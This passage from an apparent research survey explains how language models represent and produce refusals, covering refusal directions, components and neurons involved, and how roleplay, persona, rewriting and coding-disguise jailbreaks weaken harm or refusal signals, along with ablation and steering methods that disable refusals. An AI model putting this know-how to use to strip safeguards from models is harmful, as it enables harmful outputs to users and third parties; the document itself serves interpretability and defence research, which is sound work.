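The eleven categories differ in many ways besides the reason for refusing. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, the model should refuse one prompt because it can't know the answer, such as a request for an invented person's phone number, and another because answering would be unsafe, such as a request for a real private individual's number. The other two prompts are similar requests that the model should answer.

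They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT, along with a version of each that was trained further on both kinds of refusal. For each kind, they found a direction by averaging the difference in activations between the prompts to refuse and their matched controls. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79. This is higher than most of the cosines between Joad and colleagues' categories, so some of the variation among those categories may reflect differences between the sets of prompts.

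Son and colleagues trained probes to distinguish the prompts the model should refuse from their controls. Probes trained on safety refusals correctly classified 81% to 86% of the prompts about knowledge, but probes trained on knowledge refusals correctly classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. The two kinds of refusal therefore share information, but their directions are not interchangeable.

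Son and colleagues propose that the model first commits to refusing and later specifies the reason. They kept only sets in which all six models refused and answered as intended, so the results describe clear cases better than borderline ones.

The refusal direction can also vary by language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) compared English with four other languages. The Belarusian refusal direction closely matched the English one, but those for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba diverged substantially. At the layer used to compute the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost exactly perpendicular to it (cosine of about −0.01). The signal for Bashkir peaked several layers later, so comparing languages at a single layer can miss a similar process elsewhere in the model.

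### How many directions does steering need?

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines the steering dimensionality of refusal as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls it. Let S(k) be the share of replies that are coherent and show the intended change after steering with k directions. The dimensionality is t if S(k) improves up to k = t and then levels off, both for adding the directions and for removing them.

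One study tested one, two, three and five directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using three methods to find them. For refusals caused by safety training, one direction was enough, and adding more helped little. Different directions could work, since all three methods found effective directions in Qwen and two did in Llama.

Refusals were much harder to control in "general" contexts, where the prompt usually told the model to refuse every request, including harmless ones. Removing even five directions did not stop these refusals in Llama. In Qwen, it changed some of them but also made many replies incoherent. The directions for safety refusals had little effect on these refusals in either model.

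This does not show that general refusals need six or more directions, because Wang and colleagues computed the two sets of directions differently. For safety refusals, they compared activations on harmful and harmless prompts before the model replied. For general refusals, they compared activations at the end of finished replies, half of which were refusals. Those activations may reflect the refusal the model has already written more than what caused it to refuse. Obeying an instruction to refuse everything also differs from declining an unclear question, so the results may not extend to all refusals outside safety.

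### Why different vectors can have the same effect

One direction can be enough to control refusal even if the model represents refusal in a more complex way. Steering only needs to move the activation across the boundary, and many directions can do that. In the example where the model refuses if the coordinates add up to more than 5, increasing either coordinate or both could produce the same refusal, even though the steering vectors are different.

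Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found direct evidence that different steering vectors can work through the same parts of a model. They compared three vectors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, one computed as a difference in means and two produced by different kinds of training. The cosine similarities between them were only 0.10 to 0.42.

For each vector, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between the model's components, that carried its effect. About 10% of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect. About 90% or more of a smaller circuit lay within a larger one, even when the two belonged to different vectors. The circuits were also largely interchangeable, so one found with the first vector could carry most of the effect of the second. Random circuits twice as large carried less than 10% of the effect.

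Cheng and colleagues set 85% to 96% of each vector's coordinates to zero, depending on the model, and kept most of the steering effect. The important coordinates of the three vectors overlapped more than chance would predict. Two vectors can therefore have a low cosine similarity because they differ mostly in coordinates that matter little for refusal.

Joad and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into thousands of features, most of which are inactive at any one time. They ranked Gemma's features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. At each of three layers, any two of the eleven categories shared between 731 and 977 of their top 1,000 features. Steering worked best with only about ten features, so many of the shared ones may matter little. Still, the overlap fits the idea of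 a common core with smaller additions for each kind of refusal.

This helps reconcile the results, at least for steering. A shared circuit explains why different directions can all cause refusals, and the additions may explain why removing one direction leaves some refusals in place. But Cheng and colleagues traced the effects of steering, always starting from the same layer, so an ordinary prompt might produce a refusal in a different way.

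### Does the model normally decide this way?

Showing that a vector can be used to control refusal does not show that the model normally relies on it to refuse. In the example with the sum, removing the first coordinate from (3, 4) stops the refusal, but this does not mean that the model refuses whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2. That rule would wrongly predict a refusal for (3, 1), whose sum is 4, and compliance for (1, 6), whose sum is 7.

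Some evidence connects the difference-in-means direction to refusal even without steering. Arditi and colleagues added a piece of optimised text that worked as a jailbreak to 128 harmful requests to Qwen 1.8B Chat. It reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless prompts, while random text of the same length did not. They tested only one model and one such jailbreak text.

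The main difficulty is that harmful and harmless prompts differ in more than whether the model refuses them. The difference in means combines all the ways they differ, including how harmful the request is. Researchers have since found a separate direction for harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues say that their vector might represent harm or danger.

A better test compares prompts that are equally harmful but get different decisions. Joad and colleagues' data allow a version of this test in Gemma-2-9B-IT. They computed the usual direction by comparing refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones, and a second direction by comparing refused and answered harmless prompts. If the usual direction represented refusal in general, the two should be similar, but their cosine similarity was about 0.10 in the main dataset and 0.39 in a smaller one. A third direction, from refused and answered harmful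 prompts, was closer to the usual one, with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. The usual direction therefore seems to reflect decisions about harmful requests much better than mistaken refusals of harmless ones, although there were few mistaken refusals to study.

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) also held harmfulness fixed and searched small Qwen2.5 models for a single direction that separates refusal from compliance. The best candidate scored 0.73 (0.5 is chance), and none could steer the decision. A linear probe on the whole activation scored about 0.85. Kwon concludes that these models spread the decision over several dimensions. In SmolLM2-1.7B, however, a single direction was enough.

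The probe's higher score complicates this conclusion, because a linear probe also measures the activation along a single direction. It computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, and the weights define the direction. The experiment shows that the simpler candidate directions missed some of the information, but a better direction could still exist, whether or not the model uses it.

If a model refused whenever h·r exceeded a threshold c, then h·r − c would give the distance from a refused prompt's activation to the boundary of the refusal region. In models like those Kwon studied, this number could be a poor guide to which ordinary prompts are close to being answered, even if a large enough push along r reliably changes the reply.

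## Which parts of the network produce a refusal?

Every attention head and MLP adds to the residual stream, so finding a refusal direction there does not show which components produce it. Safety training might have concentrated refusal in a few heads or neurons, where it would be easy to protect but also easy to destroy, or spread it through the whole network.

In the models studied so far, attention in the early layers contributes most to distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, and MLPs in later layers make refusal words more probable. A minority of the components accounts for most of both effects, but removing a single one rarely changes the reply.

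### From detecting harm to writing a refusal

Weng and colleagues studied 18 pairs of base and instruct models. For each attention and MLP output, they measured how well a probe could use it to tell harmful from harmless prompts and how far it pushed the model towards refusing.

The second measurement starts with a refusal evidence score. They took an activation h from partway through the network and applied the model's final step to it, as if no more layers followed. This gives every token v a score z_v, which the model would normally convert into a probability. They then compared a set R of words typical of refusals with a set C of words typical of compliance:

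RES(h) = log(sum of exp(z_v) over R) − log(sum of exp(z_v) over C)

This equals the logarithm of the total probability of the refusal words divided by that of the compliance words. A component's refusal writing score is the change in RES when its output joins the stream:

RWS = RES(after) − RES(before)

Suppose that before an MLP acts, the refusal words have a total probability of 20% and the compliance words 40%. RES is then log(0.2/0.4) = −0.69. If the MLP changes the totals to 60% and 20%, RES rises to log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10, and the MLP's writing score is the increase, 1.79. Some components push towards refusal on every prompt, so Weng and colleagues subtracted the average score on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones.

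Probes worked better on attention outputs than on MLP outputs in all 36 models, especially in the early layers. Adding the early attention outputs to the residual stream made harmful and harmless prompts easier to tell apart, while adding the MLP outputs made little difference or made them slightly harder to tell apart. But the MLPs contributed more in total than attention did to writing the refusal in all 18 instruct models.

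Training also made the MLPs push more consistently towards refusal. Their pushes away from refusal were 78% as large as their pushes towards it in the base models, compared with 32% in the instruct models. The pushes towards refusal moved to later layers. The last quarter of the layers supplied 23% of them in the median base model and 64% in the median instruct model.

The move to later layers is less certain than the increase in strength. The instruct models received prompts in their chat format and the base models did not. When Weng and colleagues gave six pairs the same text, total MLP writing was higher after training in all six, but the share from the last quarter of the layers rose in only two. In Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 25% to 23%. The score may also miss early steps towards a refusal that do not yet resemble refusal words, because it applies the final step to activations that later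 layers would normally process further.

The choice of words mattered less. The MLPs wrote more than attention in 11 of the 12 combinations of three models and four ways of choosing the words. The exception was one word list for Qwen3-8B, where attention wrote slightly more.

### Interventions along the path

To test whether the signal in attention leads to what the MLPs write, Weng and colleagues paired 100 harmful prompts with similar harmless ones. While a model processed a harmless prompt, they replaced the outputs of several attention layers with those from the harmful prompt. This raised the number of harmless prompts that Qwen3-8B refused from 11 to 39. When they also reset a few later MLP outputs to their original values, refusals fell to 14. In Gemma 4 12B, refusals rose from 14 to 58 with the attention replacement and fell to 16 with the MLP reset. Most of the effect of the attention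 outputs must therefore have passed through those MLPs.

Resetting later attention outputs was much less effective than resetting the MLPs. On 50 other pairs, resetting the MLPs in Gemma 4 12B removed 83% of the shift in refusal evidence, while resetting attention in the same layers removed 19%. In Qwen3-8B, resetting the MLPs removed 79%, but resetting attention made the shift larger. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, though resetting its MLPs removed only 27%.

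It is less clear that particular MLPs are responsible. In Gemma 4 12B, a randomly chosen set of later MLPs removed 74% to 84% of the shift, depending on the direction of the swap, compared with 82% to 87% for the selected set. The gap was larger in Qwen3-8B, where the random set removed about 30% and the selected set 65% to 69%. The path is also harder to see in some models, such as Qwen3.5-9B, where replacing the attention outputs left the number of refusals unchanged at 29.

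### How many components does steering need?

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, counted the components that produce the refusal direction. In each of four models, they found the layer where removing the direction stopped the most refusals, about halfway through the network. They then treated each earlier attention layer and each earlier MLP as one component, and searched for a small set of components where removing the direction from their outputs alone had nearly the same effect as removing it from the whole stream.

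| Model | Components in the set | Share of upstream components | Steering effect kept | Attack success rate from steering only the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 27 | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 11 of 29 | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 10 of 35 | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 of 39 | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |

Between 28% and 48% of the upstream components were enough to reproduce 88% to 101% of the effect. The last column shows the results of steering the complement, the components that the search left out. If any large set of components were enough, steering the complement should work too. In Gemma and Phi it almost never did, so the search had found components that matter more than the others. In Mistral and Qwen it worked some of the time, which Siu and colleagues interpret as redundancy, meaning that the remaining components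 also contain part of the refusal signal.

Redundancy affects such counts. Suppose that four components each add 3 to a refusal signal, and the model refuses when the total exceeds 8. Removing one contribution lowers the total from 12 to 9, so the model still refuses, and no component is necessary on its own. Removing any two lowers it to 6, and the model complies. A search would find that steering two of the components is enough, but steering the other two would work equally well. Qwen3-4B has some of this redundancy, and Gemma 2 2B has almost none.

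The search also showed redundancy among the components. At the start, Siu and colleagues steered many components at once, and leaving out any single one made almost no difference in any of the four models. Differences between components appeared only after the researchers had removed many of them from the set.

Siu and colleagues found that the largest single contributions to the refusal direction came from attention, which seems to conflict with Weng and colleagues' results. The MLPs' contributions were smaller and more spread out, and two in Qwen3-4B pointed away from refusal. But Siu and colleagues measured contributions to a direction halfway through the network, while Weng and colleagues measured the push towards refusal words, much of which comes later. Both results would make sense if attention supplied most of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts and later MLPs converted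 it into words. MLPs also made up most of every set in the table, so they matter for steering even though each contributes less.

Siu and colleagues also report that the refusal direction is concentrated in some of its coordinates within the selected components. They kept only the largest coordinates, enough to make up 95% of the direction's squared length. These were 51% to 54% of the coordinates, and steering the selected components with them kept 86% to 99% of the full effect. A random direction would be almost as sparse, because the largest 55% of a long list of normally distributed random numbers also account for 95% of its squared length. The result shows that steering keeps most of its effect without the small coordinates, but it is weak evidence that particular coordinates are dedicated to refusal.

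### A head that starts a refusal without writing much of it

An attention layer contains many heads, so searching by head can find much smaller parts. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) used politically censored subjects and harmful requests to look for heads that connect the detection of a sensitive topic with a refusal. Of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B, Frank singled out one in layer 17 as a "gate". It attends to the sensitive words in the prompt, and removing it weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads tested, which Frank calls amplifiers.

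The gate itself contributes less than 1% of the output and ranked 292nd among the heads on this measure, so a search for the heads that contribute most to refusal words would have missed it. Ranking components by their direct contribution to the output can pick out different parts of the process than ranking them by what depends on them.

The gate's influence is measurable but small. Frank compared how improbable a fixed reply was after a sensitive prompt and after a matched ordinary one. Giving the gate its ordinary output during the sensitive prompt closed 1.1% of the gap. Here, too, many parts contribute to a refusal but few are necessary. In Phi-4-mini, removing the corresponding head left all 30 test refusals in place, and removing 26 heads from several layers left 18. A similar removal in Gemma-2-2B stopped one refusal in 30.

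Larger models may depend even less on individual heads. Frank compared a smaller and a larger model from each of four families, and the strongest head always had less effect in the larger one. Some researchers try to reduce this dependence by training models to spread safety over more heads.

Frank also found a smaller role for MLPs than Weng and colleagues did. In Qwen3-8B, MLPs supplied only about 23% of the direct push towards refusal. The two studies' figures are not quite comparable, because Frank used different prompts and compared refusal words with the words of a matched answer. Still, the balance between attention and MLPs seems to depend on the type of request and the method of measurement.

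### Neurons and layers

Claims about neurons seem more localised because they involve such a small percentage of the network. In *SoK: a Comprehensive Causality Analysis Framework for Large Language Model Security*, Zhao, Li and Sun (2025) trained a classifier on each layer's activations and treated the coordinates with unusually large weights as safety-critical neurons. These made up about 1% to 2% of the neurons in the Llama2-7B layers they describe. Switching them off in every layer raised the attack success rate on harmful requests from 0% to 46.8%.

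Switching off the neurons in only one group of layers had a much weaker effect. The success rate was 10.8% for an early group, 8.0% for a middle group and 0.4% for a late group. These add up to 19.2%, less than half of the 46.8% for all layers. The three groups cover 21 of the model's 32 layers, so the other 11 may explain some of the difference. The rest is consistent with redundancy, since neurons in the untouched layers can still produce a refusal until enough of them are off.

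The figure of 1% to 2% is weak evidence of how concentrated refusal is, because it depends on the cut-off used. Zhao and colleagues counted a neuron as critical if its weight was more than 2.5 standard deviations from the average, and about 1.2% of values in any normal distribution lie that far out.

They also removed runs of consecutive layers, after which more than 91% of harmful requests succeeded in Llama2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The scoring was generous, because a request counted as a success if removing any run of layers produced a harmful answer. In Llama2-7B, the runs whose removal worked mostly included early layers, and late layers almost never mattered. This fits the idea that early layers detect harm, but it seems to conflict with the idea that late MLPs write the refusal. One possible explanation is that several late MLPs do similar work, so the model can lose a few and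 still refuse.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for neurons that support refusals in several languages, including English, Chinese, Thai, Bengali and Nepali. They define a neuron as a row or column of an attention layer's weights, so their count excludes the MLPs. For each language, they took the 3% of neurons with the most influence when the model processed harmful prompts, and discarded those that were also in the top 3% for ordinary prompts. This removed more than 90% of the selected neurons, leaving less than 0.3% of the total as safety neurons.

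Switching off these neurons raised the average attack success rate from 15.6% to 41.5% in Qwen3-8B and from 30.2% to 67.0% in Llama3.1-8B. Switching off the same number of random neurons changed the rate by about one percentage point or less, so the effect depends on which neurons are switched off. Some of these neurons affect refusals in more than one language. When Zhang and colleagues switched off only the safety neurons that a language shared with English, the average success rate in the other languages rose from 18.1% to 27.6% in Qwen3-8B and from 34.3% to 40.7% in Llama3.1-8B. These increases are modest, and most of the refusals remained.

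### Experts

Many recent models replace each MLP with a set of smaller networks called experts. For every token, a router selects a few experts and combines their outputs. In this mixture-of-experts design, a few experts could in principle produce the refusals, and earlier studies identified "safety experts" that the router selects more often for harmful prompts.

*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) compared ordinary refusal steering with steering based on a single expert in GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Steering with an ordinary refusal direction, computed from a layer's whole output, gave attack success rates between 66% and 94%. The best vector computed from a single expert's output achieved 78% of the ordinary effect on average. When the expert had to be at the layer and token position where ordinary steering worked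 best, the average fell to 54%.

The 78% figure does not mean that one expert produces 78% of the refusal, because an expert's input already contains everything that earlier layers have added, and its output can reflect a decision made in those layers. Marbut and colleagues also forced every token through the expert when they computed its vector, whereas the router would normally have sent many of them to other experts.

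How much more often the router sent harmful prompts to an expert had little relation to how well that expert's vector suppressed refusal. The supposed safety experts gave better vectors than randomly chosen experts only in GPT-OSS 20B. Even in that model, the routing probability is spread broadly. The top four of 32 experts receive 15% of it, compared with 12.5% if all experts were equally likely, so looking only at the top expert makes the routing seem more specialised than it is.

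The location of refusal may also depend on where the instruction to refuse comes from. In Mixtral, the best expert at the fixed location produced 49% of the ordinary steering effect without a system prompt, but only 1% with a longer system prompt that included safety guidelines. Marbut and colleagues suggest that experts store the refusals learned in training, while attention brings in refusals based on instructions in the system prompt. They did not isolate attention to test this, and the system prompt made almost no such difference in OLMoE.

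### Is there a separate safety region in the weights?

If the same weights always produced refusals, developers could lock them before training a model further. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, set three conditions for calling a set of weights a safety region. Changing the weights should change how safely the model behaves, it should leave other abilities intact, and searches with different sets of harmful prompts should find the same region.

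They tested the third condition with four published methods, which look for individual weights, neurons, whole layers, or entries in the small add-on matrices used for cheap fine-tuning. They ran the methods on ten datasets and measured the overlap as

overlap = number of items found with all ten datasets / number found with at least one

An overlap of 1 would mean that every search found the same region. For individual weights and neurons, the overlap was between 0.28 and 0.72. It fell to between 0.14 and 0.37 after the weights and neurons that were also important for ordinary tasks were removed. For the add-on matrices in one Mistral model, it was 0.01. An attempt to reproduce the published result for whole layers failed.

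This measure is strict. If each search found 100 weights, 90 of them common to all ten searches and 10 unique, the overlap would be 90/190 = 0.47, even though any two searches would share 90 of their 100 weights. The first results are therefore compatible with a sizeable common core. The drop after removing generally useful weights is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that much of this core supports the model's general abilities.

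Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, reached a similar conclusion by studying changes in the weights. In five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they found the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights. They then trained the models further, on either mathematics or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the weight change along those directions. In both cases, this preserved more of what the models had learned than keeping the part along random directions, so the main directions seem to be ones in which training strongly affects behaviour of any kind.

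Filtering did not separate harmfulness from mathematical ability either. Ponkshe and colleagues trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the resulting change along the main directions. Harmfulness fell about as fast as it did when they removed random directions, while accuracy in mathematics fell faster.

They also report that harmful and harmless prompts produce overlapping patterns of activation. This is compatible with the success of probes and refusal directions, because activations vary in thousands of ways unrelated to harm, and two groups can share almost all of this variation but still differ along one direction. A direction that controls refusal can therefore exist in a model that has no separate part for safety.

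### What "localised" can mean

Refusal can be called "localised" in the sense that two thirds of the upstream components make little difference to steering, as in Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4-mini. The term can also refer to depth, since most of the MLPs that Siu and colleagues selected are in neighbouring layers just before the point of steering. It cannot mean that refusal sits in one place when the remaining third of the components are involved.

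These components partly meet the first two conditions of Li and colleagues. Steering them changes refusals, and it does less damage than steering everything upstream. In Phi-4-mini, steering all the upstream components lowered the score on a broad knowledge test by 22.4 percentage points, while steering only the selected components, along the largest coordinates, lowered it by 2.0 points. The difference was much smaller in the other three models, where steering all the upstream components lowered the score by less than 2 points.

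The evidence on the third condition is only partial. Many steps of the search involved near-ties between components, so Siu and colleagues repeated it with ties broken at random. In each model, 8 to 12 components appeared in every run, while 3 to 9 others appeared in only some. All the runs used the same prompts, so they do not show whether different harmful requests would lead to the same core. The size of the set also depends on how much loss of effect one accepts, and with other cut-offs it ranged from 20% to 56% of the upstream components.

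This redundancy protects refusals against the loss of individual parts, but much less against a change that affects all of them. Zhao and colleagues found that switching off critical neurons in only the late group of layers in Llama2-7B gave an attack success rate of 0.4%, while steering along a single direction in those layers gave 54.8%. The components that support a refusal all add to the same residual stream, so one vector can cancel many of their contributions at once.

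## Do jailbreaks hide the harm from the model, or stop it from acting on what it sees?

Detecting harm and refusing are partly separate steps inside a model, so a jailbreak could interfere with either one. In a recognition failure, the jailbreak disguises the request so that the model's activations no longer mark it as harmful. In a refusal failure, the activations still mark the request as harmful, but the model does not refuse.

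Suppose we summarise an activation with two numbers, one for harmfulness and one for refusal, and the model refuses when the refusal number exceeds 2. A direct harmful request gives (3, 3). A jailbreak that gives (0, 0) is a recognition failure, and one that gives (3, 0) is a refusal failure. The model complies in both cases, so we can't tell from the reply alone which failure happened. But a monitor that reads the harmfulness number would catch (3, 0) and miss (0, 0).

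### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for signals of harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models. They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. The model has processed the full request by both points, but it refuses much less often when the markers are missing, which suggests that a refusal can form while the model processes them.

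For each position, the researchers formed one cluster of activations from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to the activations from the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused.

| Mistake | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
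|---|---|---|
| Answering a harmful request | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Refusing a harmless request | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Activations at the end of the instruction group by how harmful the request is, while those at the end of the prompt group by what the model goes on to do. Zhao and colleagues point out that activations at the end of the prompt might still represent harmfulness, and might group this way because the model misjudges some harmful requests and answers them.

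Zhao and colleagues used steering to decide between these explanations. They computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not tell the two apart by counting refusals. They therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The table gives the typical answers.

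| Request | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the refusal direction to harmful requests changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which is the opposite of what a harmfulness direction should do. The refusal direction seems to make negative words more likely whatever the question is. The results for harmless requests are weak evidence on their own, because a vector with no effect would also leave the answer at "No".

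In the online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly encodes outputting refusal words, and that without the fixed choice of answers a steered model might either decline or say something like "No". They left open whether models represent declining as a concept. Khindkar and Povarova's results also suggest a link to refusal wording, since adding a refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B-IT increased the safety vocabulary of replies that were already refusals.

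### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues then tested jailbreaks that used optimised text, persuasion and prompt templates. The refusal signal was low for jailbreak prompts overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them. Based on this result, they proposed a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request as harmful if the model's activation at the end of the instruction is closer to the harmful cluster than to the harmless one.

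Latent Guard, which uses Qwen2's own activations to detect harmful prompts, identified 75% of the harmful persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2. Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content, identified 17.8%. By Latent Guard's measure, about three quarters of these jailbreaks were failures to refuse, and the rest were failures to recognise harm.

Training the models further to accept harmful requests had little effect on the harmfulness signal, so Latent Guard could still detect those requests. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do, so a detector built from one kind of harm may miss others.

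### Roleplay

Roleplay is a useful test because the harmful request stays visible in the prompt. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) put requests from two standard collections inside four "wrappers", each with a persona, a scenario and instructions for the answer. For every harmful request, they wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic, form and type of output. They tested Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of harmful requests without a wrapper, and between 0% and 10.4% on average with one, depending on the model and the collection.

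To see what the wrapper did to the harm signal, they compared two differences. Let r be the average activation on the harmful requests minus the average on their harmless counterparts, without a wrapper, and let δ be the same difference with the wrapper. The share of the original contrast that remains along its original direction is

ρ = δ·r / |r|²

If r = (4, 0) and δ = (3, 1), then ρ = 12/16 = 0.75. If δ shrinks to (0.4, 0.3), then ρ = 1.6/16 = 0.1.

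Chowdhury and colleagues calculated ρ at the tokens of the request and at the tokens that open the model's turn, just before it writes anything. Three models had enough examples of both refusing and answering wrapped requests to compare the two. In their late layers, on one of the collections, when the wrapper prevented a refusal, ρ was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the model's turn. When the model refused despite the wrapper, ρ at the start of its turn was 0.26 to 0.30.

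This looks like a refusal failure, but part of the result follows from the models processing text from left to right. The part of the wrapper that comes after the request can't change the activations at the request. The wrapper weakens the contrast at the start of the reply even when the model refuses. When the model complies, the contrast is weaker still, at roughly 0.12, compared with 0.28 when it refuses.

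For Llama and Qwen, the prompts with the wrapper also left out a one-line system prompt, which could have affected the results. Gemma had no system prompt in either condition and showed the same pattern, with a ρ of 0.80 at the request, 0.11 at the start of a compliant reply and 0.26 at the start of a refusal.

### Reversing the effect of roleplay

Chowdhury and colleagues next changed the activations at the start of the reply without changing the prompt. Adding the missing contrast, r − δ, restored refusals in up to 100% of cases. Removing the direction of r from the activations for plain harmful requests stopped up to 96.8% of refusals. These results show that the activations can control refusal, but the figures overstate how reliably, because they come from the best settings and the directions were tested on the same requests used to compute them.

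Separate tests showed that the effect of each part of the wrapper depends on the other parts. In prompts without a persona, adding the scenario to the answer instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points on average, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Both had smaller effects alone. Adding a persona when both were already present raised harmful compliance by 12.4 points. Testing a persona or a fictional setting on its own therefore doesn't show how much effect it has in combination with other parts.

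The researchers also tried to undo the effect of individual parts of the jailbreak prompts, using requests they had held back for testing. When there was no persona, steering the activations towards their average in prompts without the scenario reduced harmful compliance by 13 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model. With a persona, the effects were less consistent, and the steering did almost nothing in Qwen3-14B. The steering also increased refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. Especially in Gemma, it seems to have caused refusals in general without restoring the link between harm and refusal.

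Chowdhury and colleagues cut harmful compliance in Llama by 56.2 points with a narrower change. They took the outputs of three attention heads from a prompt without the scenario and put them into the same prompt with the scenario added. The opposite swap raised harmful compliance by only 20.5 points, so the scenario must also work through other parts of the network. The researchers could not establish what the heads respond to, because swaps between different wordings of the same instruction also changed compliance.

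### Attacks that lower the harm signal

Other jailbreaks do seem to hide the harm from the model. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal signals for three types of successful attack on Llama-3.1-8B and found a different pattern for each.

| Attack | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning a persona | High | Low |
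| Repeated rewriting by another model | Low | High |
| Disguising the request as a coding task | Low | Low |

Qwen-2.5-7B gave similar results. The persona attack results fit those of the roleplay study, and the coding disguise produced activations close to those of harmless prompts, as expected if the model did not recognise the harm. The model complied with the rewritten prompts despite a high refusal signal, which is harder to explain. Either a later process overrides this signal, or the direction responds to some other property of the rewritten prompts.

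Chua and colleagues also looked for both signals in the first 32 tokens of the reply. The harmfulness signal became strong again for the persona and rewriting attacks, and rose to a moderate level for the coding disguise. The signal can therefore be weak when the model processes a request and still appear when it writes its answer. They measured each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which biases the comparison somewhat towards this finding.

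Their training results are an indirect check, because they trained the models to activate both directions together on harmful prompts. This should help less against an attack that leaves no harm signal to build on. In Llama, the success rate fell from 47.0% to 6.0% for the rewriting attack, but only from 35.0% to 29.0% for the coding disguise. However, ordinary training on refusals showed the same contrast, with success rates of 4.7% for rewriting and 45.5% for the coding disguise, so the disguise may be hard to train against for reasons unrelated to these two directions.

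### Do different jailbreaks share a mechanism?

If each type of jailbreak worked in its own way, reversing the internal effect of one should do little against the others. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found that it often stops them. For each type, they computed

jailbreak vector = average of (activation with the jailbreak − activation without it)

over many harmful requests. They did this for Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B, which are easy to jailbreak, and for three Llama models that are harder. In the first four models, the vectors for different types had average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66. Subtracting the vector for one type while the model ran also stopped most jailbreaks of other types, including those that used unreadable optimised text.

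In most of the models, the jailbreak vectors pointed partly away from the harmfulness direction, so their common effect might be to weaken the harm signal. Ball and colleagues tested this by removing the harmfulness direction from each vector and steering again with the result. The table shows how many jailbreaks still worked, out of a set that had all succeeded before steering.

| Model | Full jailbreak vector subtracted | Vector without its harmfulness part subtracted | Random vector subtracted |
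|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

In the first three models, the vectors lost much of their effect when the harmfulness part was removed, but they still did better than random vectors. Weakening the harm signal is therefore a large part, but not all, of what these jailbreaks have in common. In MPT 7B, the shared effect depends almost entirely on something else.

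The drop in the harm signal did not predict how often a jailbreak succeeded. Distracting tasks and requests for poems lowered the signal most but were not the most successful. One persona jailbreak lowered it relatively little in Qwen1.5 14B but succeeded about 96% of the time.

These results seem to conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, but the two groups may have measured different things. Ball and colleagues computed their harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction, and they acknowledge that activations around the markers there also encode the decision to refuse. When they averaged over all the tokens of the request instead, harmfulness fell less in every model except MPT 7B. Some of the apparent fall in harmfulness could therefore be a fall in refusal.

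### Images and a separate jailbreak state

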